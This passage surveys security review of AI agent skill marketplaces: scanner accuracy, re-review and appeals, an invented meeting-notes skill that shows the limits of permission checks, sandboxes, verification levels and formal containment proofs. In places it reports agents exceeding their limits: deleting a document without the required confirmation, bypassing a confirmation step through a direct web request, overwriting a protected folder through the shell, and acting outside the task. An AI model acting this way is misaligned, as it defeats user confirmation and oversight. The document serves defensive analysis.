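The scanners' disagreement matters under a rule like the one at skills.sh, which excludes a skill only if it fails every audit. With these three scanners, that rule would remove at most 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan labeled malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them.

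### Missed problems and false alarms

To measure accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers flagged a skill if they had a definite concern that warranted human review. They did not flag a skill just for having a sensitive capability if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards seemed adequate.

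| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner based on a language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

The reviewers would still have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These rates apply to the small pool of skills whose exact files the researchers could verify, not to the whole registry. VirusTotal scored low partly because the reviewers considered whether a skill properly discloses its access, which antivirus engines aren't designed to judge.

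False alarms can be far more common than this when a scanner reports every suspicious line. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at their firm, Workloft. They read all 276 findings that the scanner rated high or critical and judged 269 (97.5%) to be wrong. Some of the wrong findings came from documentation and test files, and others from skills that quoted a malicious instruction to warn the agent against it.

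All seven accurate findings concerned access. Three were about settings the firm had deliberately kept broad, and four were about older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. None involved malice, so someone looking only for malware would have counted all 276 findings as false alarms.

Workloft audited only its own fleet and 61 skills and commands from a plugin catalogue that it had not installed, so the 97.5% does not predict the error rate in a public marketplace. It also ran only SkillSpector's fixed rules, not its language model. But the result does show how much reading a strict rule can create. Blocking everything with a high or critical finding would have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless items. The same rule stopped nine of ten malicious skills that Workloft created as a test, so switching the scanner off would also be risky.

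### Powers that marketplaces could borrow from app stores

A skill, or text it fetches, can change after review, so an approval covers only what the reviewer saw. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore repeat their reviews. Anthropic scans each new version of a listed plugin and keeps offering the old one until the new one is published. OpenAI reviews every new package a developer wants to publish. It also scans connected MCP servers daily and withholds new or changed tool definitions until they pass automated checks.

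All three companies also let authors contest mistakes, which matters because scanners make so many. Anthropic lets a developer appeal each decision once, and OpenAI accepts appeals against rejections and automated findings. ClawHub can lift a hold if it confirms a false positive, and authors can download the scan results for a blocked version to see what to fix.

*Version-bound profiles* are less developed. Pandey and colleagues proposed that someone other than a skill's author describe each version's capabilities. Xiong and Zhang add that a registry should show which version and evidence a review covered, when it happened, and whether it was a metadata check, an automated scan or a human inspection. Without those details, users can't tell whether a reassuring label applies to the version they are about to install.

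*Peer comparison* would be harder for skill marketplaces to copy. Google could warn developers about unusual permissions because every Android app lists the permissions it requests. A skill marketplace would have to infer most capabilities from a skill's files, and some of the most powerful capabilities are too common to stand out. Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell commands in 58% of readable ClawHub skills and of network access in 57%. Comparison would work better for rarer kinds of access within a narrow group of skills, such as password access among document formatters. The marketplace would also need to stop bulk publishers from filling a group with near-identical skills, which ClawHub already bans.

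A marketplace could require a *justification form* only when a scan finds access that the skill's description doesn't explain. SkillSpector gave least-privilege warnings for 9,641 skills, or 14% of those in Koc and colleagues' data. Authors would answer only for their own skills, but the marketplace would have to assess thousands of answers, many about harmless access. OpenAI's current approach to tool labels takes less work, since developers explain themselves only if they appeal against an automated finding.

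Evidence from phone rationales suggests that a form should ask for facts a reviewer can check, such as which credential the skill reads and which service receives it. The marketplace could store the answers with the version's profile and compare them with the next version. This would be difficult for a directory that imports skills from GitHub automatically, because the authors may not know that it lists their work.

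## Where natural language limits the checks: a worked example

A reviewer can check a named credential or web address against a skill's code, but much of a skill is ordinary prose that a model will interpret later. The following invented skill writes meeting notes, and its author means no harm.

| Part of the skill | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description | Turns meeting transcripts into clear notes and helps the team follow up. |
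| allowed-tools | Read, Write, Bash |
| Instruction 1 | Read the transcript and any other files that give useful context. |
| Instruction 2 | Save a summary in the notes folder, with decisions and action items. |
| Instruction 3 | Where people disagreed, record the project lead's view as the decision. |
| Instruction 4 | Run share.py to send the notes to whoever needs them. |
| Script | share.py reads the notes and an access key, then posts the notes to a channel in the team's chat service. The agent supplies the channel's name. |

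Two colleagues use the skill after a budget meeting. Ruth types, "Summarize this morning's budget meeting for me." Daniel asks for the same summary and adds, "Post it in the finance channel."

### Running the four checks

The code check compares the tools the skill lists with those it uses. The agent needs Read for the transcript, Write for the summary and Bash to run share.py, so the check finds no unused tools.

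The description check compares the declared set D with the actual set A, as BIV does. A contains reading files, writing files, running programs, reading a secret and sending data over the network. The metadata clearly declares the first three. Whether it declares the other two depends on how one reads "helps the team follow up". If following up includes posting notes to a chat service, which requires a key, the skill passes. On a narrower reading, both are under-declarations.

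For the peer comparison, suppose a marketplace has 200 other meeting-notes skills, of which 60 send data over the network and 24 read an access key. Even the rarer capability appears in 12% of them, well above the 3% limit that Google used for Android apps.

The contextual check applies SkillScope's rule to each request. Ruth did not ask the agent to post anything, and it can finish her summary without posting, so posting is both unauthorized and unnecessary for her request. Daniel did ask it to post, so posting is authorized for his request.

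| Check | Output for Ruth | Output for Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Code | No unused tools | No unused tools |
| Description | Zero or two under-declarations, depending on the reading | Zero or two under-declarations, depending on the reading |
| Peer comparison | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Contextual | Posting exceeds the request | Posting passes |

### A shell permission covers most others

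The code check found nothing because Bash permits so many actions. With a shell, the agent can run share.py, but it can also delete files, download a program or copy the user's keys to a website. As Pandey and colleagues point out, even an accurate declaration can't establish the limits of what an agent does through a shell or a script.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* tested this problem on Deep Agents, an open-source agent product from LangChain. A rule against changing a protected folder stopped the agent's file-editing tool, but a script run through the shell overwrote a file in the folder. When the researchers required approval for every shell command, they could reject the harmful command and still approve one that produced a report.

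Approving each command works only while users read what they approve. A sandbox is better because it can block access whatever the command is. For the notes skill, it could expose only the transcript and notes folders and allow connections only to the chat service. The agent product must enforce those limits in code. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that a product may instead only instruct the model to limit its file access, and that the product's security depends on which method it uses.

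Even a well-built sandbox would let the agent post Ruth's notes, because it has to allow the same connection for Daniel.

### The description is also an instruction

A reviewer reads "helps the team follow up" to learn what the skill is for, but the phrase also helps the agent decide when to use it. Broader wording could therefore lead the agent to use the skill more often and make more of the skill's actions look justified. This phrase, for example, could cover emailing everyone who attended, adding tasks to their calendars or opening tickets in a project tracker.

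*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) argues that the format causes the problem because packaging prose instructions with scripts removes the distinction between specifying a capability and executing code.

Skill authors could narrow such phrases by saying what a skill doesn't do. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched 878 cybersecurity skills for four cues that could help readers judge what a skill will and won't do.

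| Cue in the text | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| What the skill works from, such as inputs or tools | 92.1% |
| What it produces | 63.0% |
| Where it does or does not apply | 51.4% |
| An example task, sample or expected result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

Only 20 skills had all four cues, fewer than the 5.7% or so that would have them if the cues occurred independently. The meeting-notes skill names its input and output but gives no boundary or example.

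Wen measured cues in the text rather than users' understanding. The program looked for headings and phrases such as "Scope" and "does not", so it could record a boundary cue even if the skill limited nothing important. Nobody checked the program's classifications by hand. Cybersecurity skills may also differ from other skills.

A typed capability list would leave less room for interpretation. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes nine types, most of them tied to a particular target:

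- reading files, making changes that can be undone, and making changes that cannot
- connecting to a web host, publishing to a channel, and paying
- using a named tool, starting a program, and changing the structure of a database

The notes skill's author would have to write something like "publish(finance channel)", which could not be read as including email. The list has no type for reading an access key, though Metere intends it as a minimum that others can extend. A reviewer would still need the description to judge whether a notes skill should publish anything.

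### The user's request changes what the skill needs

The skill's permission list has to be broad enough for Daniel, which makes it too broad for Ruth. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a similar gap in an agent that could read past conversations and send Slack messages. Those permissions did not mean the user had authorized the agent to send information to a recipient named in an attacker's instruction.

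The best reply is a narrow grant of access for each task. Ruth's grant would let the agent read the transcript and save the notes. Daniel's would also let it post that one file once to the finance channel.

Writing such grants accurately is difficult. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a paper on learning them from a skill's procedures, cites a test called AuthBench in which coding agents often omitted permissions they needed and included others they didn't. It also cites a test in which models that delegated work to other agents tended to grant them too much access. Instruction 1 would cause both problems, because nobody can list every useful file in advance. Last year's budget may be useful context, for example, but the personnel files are not.

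A correct grant also doesn't determine what belongs in the notes. If the meeting touched on a colleague's salary, the agent would use the same permission to post Daniel's notes whether or not they included the salary.

### The same instructions can lead to different actions

Instruction 4 tells the agent to send the notes to "whoever needs them". The agent might choose the finance channel in one run and a company-wide channel in another. *Skillware* (2026) observes that natural language can guide execution without the grammar or determinism of a programming language.

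*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a test of six models, each run ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for their arguments, the inputs an agent gives a tool. The similarity of arguments was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests and 0.72 for the others. Variation in arguments did not predict failure at the task, and many of the differences were harmless, such as the phrasing of a search. But the name of a chat channel is also an argument, and changing it sends the notes to different people.

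Those models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) used newer ones and recorded every command, file and network host across three runs of 77 tasks. In 18% of the tasks where all three runs passed the tests of the final result, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in 17% it had not used the guidance in the skill it was given. A correct result is therefore weak evidence of what the agent accessed along the way.

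Agents can also interpret safety rules in unexpected ways. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 402 OpenClaw skills and found that 120 (29.9%) could violate their safety specifications without an attack. One document management skill required the user's confirmation before deleting a document "in interactive mode". The agent decided it was not in interactive mode and deleted the document without asking. The test searched for requests that would cause failures, including ones with claims of urgency or authority, so the 29.9% doesn't measure how often skills fail in ordinary use.

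In another case from the same study, the skill's command for publishing a document did not exist. The agent instead sent a request straight to the web service, which bypassed the confirmation step. The notes skill similarly doesn't tell the agent what to do if share.py fails. Such gaps are probably common. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) reports a rate of only 18.5% for error-handling instructions in the SKILL.md files it studied.

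Repeated runs are the natural reply. Li and colleagues ran each request three times and combined the results, so a violation in any run counted. This catches common behaviour but often misses rare behaviour. If the agent picks the wrong channel in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

three runs: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

60 runs: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) used similar reasoning to choose 60 runs for their planned study of how reliably agents select skills. Even 60 clean runs cover only one model and one wording of the request, so a marketplace would have to repeat them whenever either changed.

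An author can instead leave fewer decisions to the model. *SIGIL* (2026) translates a skill's prose into typed steps that a program can execute, but leaves some steps to a model. A fixed channel in share.py would remove one source of variation, but Daniel could then post only to that channel.

The model that performs a check can also give different results for the same input. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a report that one scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs, even with its randomness setting at zero. The description check on the notes skill depended on one phrase, so its result could easily change between runs too.

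### Steering the agent without a permission

Suppose most people at the budget meeting opposed a cut that the project lead wanted. Under instruction 3, Ruth's notes would record the cut as the team's decision. The agent would only have read the transcript and saved the notes, as Ruth had asked. The contextual check would pass because no information would have reached anyone else.

Wu and colleagues, who built SkillScope, acknowledge that a skill can shape an agent's decisions as well as its effects on files and services. *Learning When Skills Work* (2026) compared successive versions of skills and found that persistent behaviours usually occurred in more than 60% of runs and occasional ones in fewer than 20%. The paper takes this gap as a sign that instructions systematically change what agents do.

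Typed lists, sandboxes and narrow grants can't help here, because instruction 3 uses no additional access. The best test is to compare the results with and without the instruction. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) uses paired runs to find failures that a skill introduces, much as SkillScope removes an action to see whether the task needs it. If a tester removed instruction 3 and a disagreement then appeared in the notes, that would show the instruction had kept it out.

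Someone still has to decide which version is right. Instruction 3 may produce accurate notes for a team whose lead has the final say, but it produces false ones for a team that votes. The tester also has to try the skill on a meeting where people disagreed, since the sentence changes nothing when everyone agrees.

### Verification levels

Metere argues that a runtime, the program that loads skills and carries out an agent's actions, should treat every skill as untrusted code until somebody verifies it. Without verification, the runtime would have to ask a person to approve every action it cannot undo, and people would soon approve the requests without reading them. The proposal has four levels.

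| Level | Evidence | When the runtime may stop to ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within its capability list | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents prompted to act destructively | As for Declared |
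| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for Declared |

A skill can reach the Tested level only if its effects match the runtime's log. Each change to the test files must match a recorded approved action, and vice versa. Metere ran this comparison 27,000 times in simulations, and it made no mistakes. This is limited evidence of reliability, because the simulated faults were the four kinds that the comparison should detect by definition.

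The comparison covers the operation and its target but not the content. If the agent posts notes that record a false decision to the approved channel, the log and the effects still match.

### What a containment proof covers

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out how to reach the Formal level. The property to prove is *capability containment*. For every session,

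capabilities that appear in the session ⊆ D

where D is again the declared set. The method has three parts:

1. An analyser reads the scripts without running them and works out every effect they could have. If a script starts a program that the analyser hasn't examined, it assumes that the program could do anything.
2. A typed gate rejects any tool call whose capability is not in D. This part works whatever the model decides, because it assumes that the model may attempt anything.
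3. A solver searches all sequences of calls up to a set length, typically about 100, for one that changes something without an approved record in the log.

In an example from the paper, a skill that summarized web pages declared two capabilities. The analyser found that its script also saved pages to a cache folder, so the skill's author had to declare that or change the script. The same step would catch share.py if the notes skill declared only reading and writing files. The notes skill's author would also have to replace the general Bash permission with permission to run only that script, since an arbitrary shell command could do anything.

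A successful proof would therefore be a strong answer to the shell problem. It would also limit the effects of varying interpretation, because no run could carry out an undeclared kind of action. (The definition counts refused calls too, and a model can always attempt one, so the gate really establishes only that undeclared calls never take effect.)

The proof would not show that D is suitable. Metere explicitly allows over-declaration, so an author could make the proof easier by declaring more. The proof also would not cover what the agent tells the user in ordinary messages, changes that someone else makes between an approval and the action, or approvals obtained by pressure or trickery. Instruction 3 could still put a false decision in Ruth's notes.

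The proof could remove a safeguard. If the notes skill were unverified, the runtime would ask Ruth before posting, because nobody can reliably take back a message that others have read. At the Formal level, publishing to the finance channel would be in D, and the runtime would let the agent post without asking her.

Metere's guarantee also assumes that the runtime is correct and that every call passes through the gate. The released version searches scripts for known text patterns instead of doing the full analysis that the proof requires, so it could miss an effect written in an unfamiliar way. Operators can substitute stronger analysers. They could also keep the prompt for any irreversible action that the user's request doesn't mention, which would let Daniel's post go ahead but would pause the agent to ask Ruth about hers.
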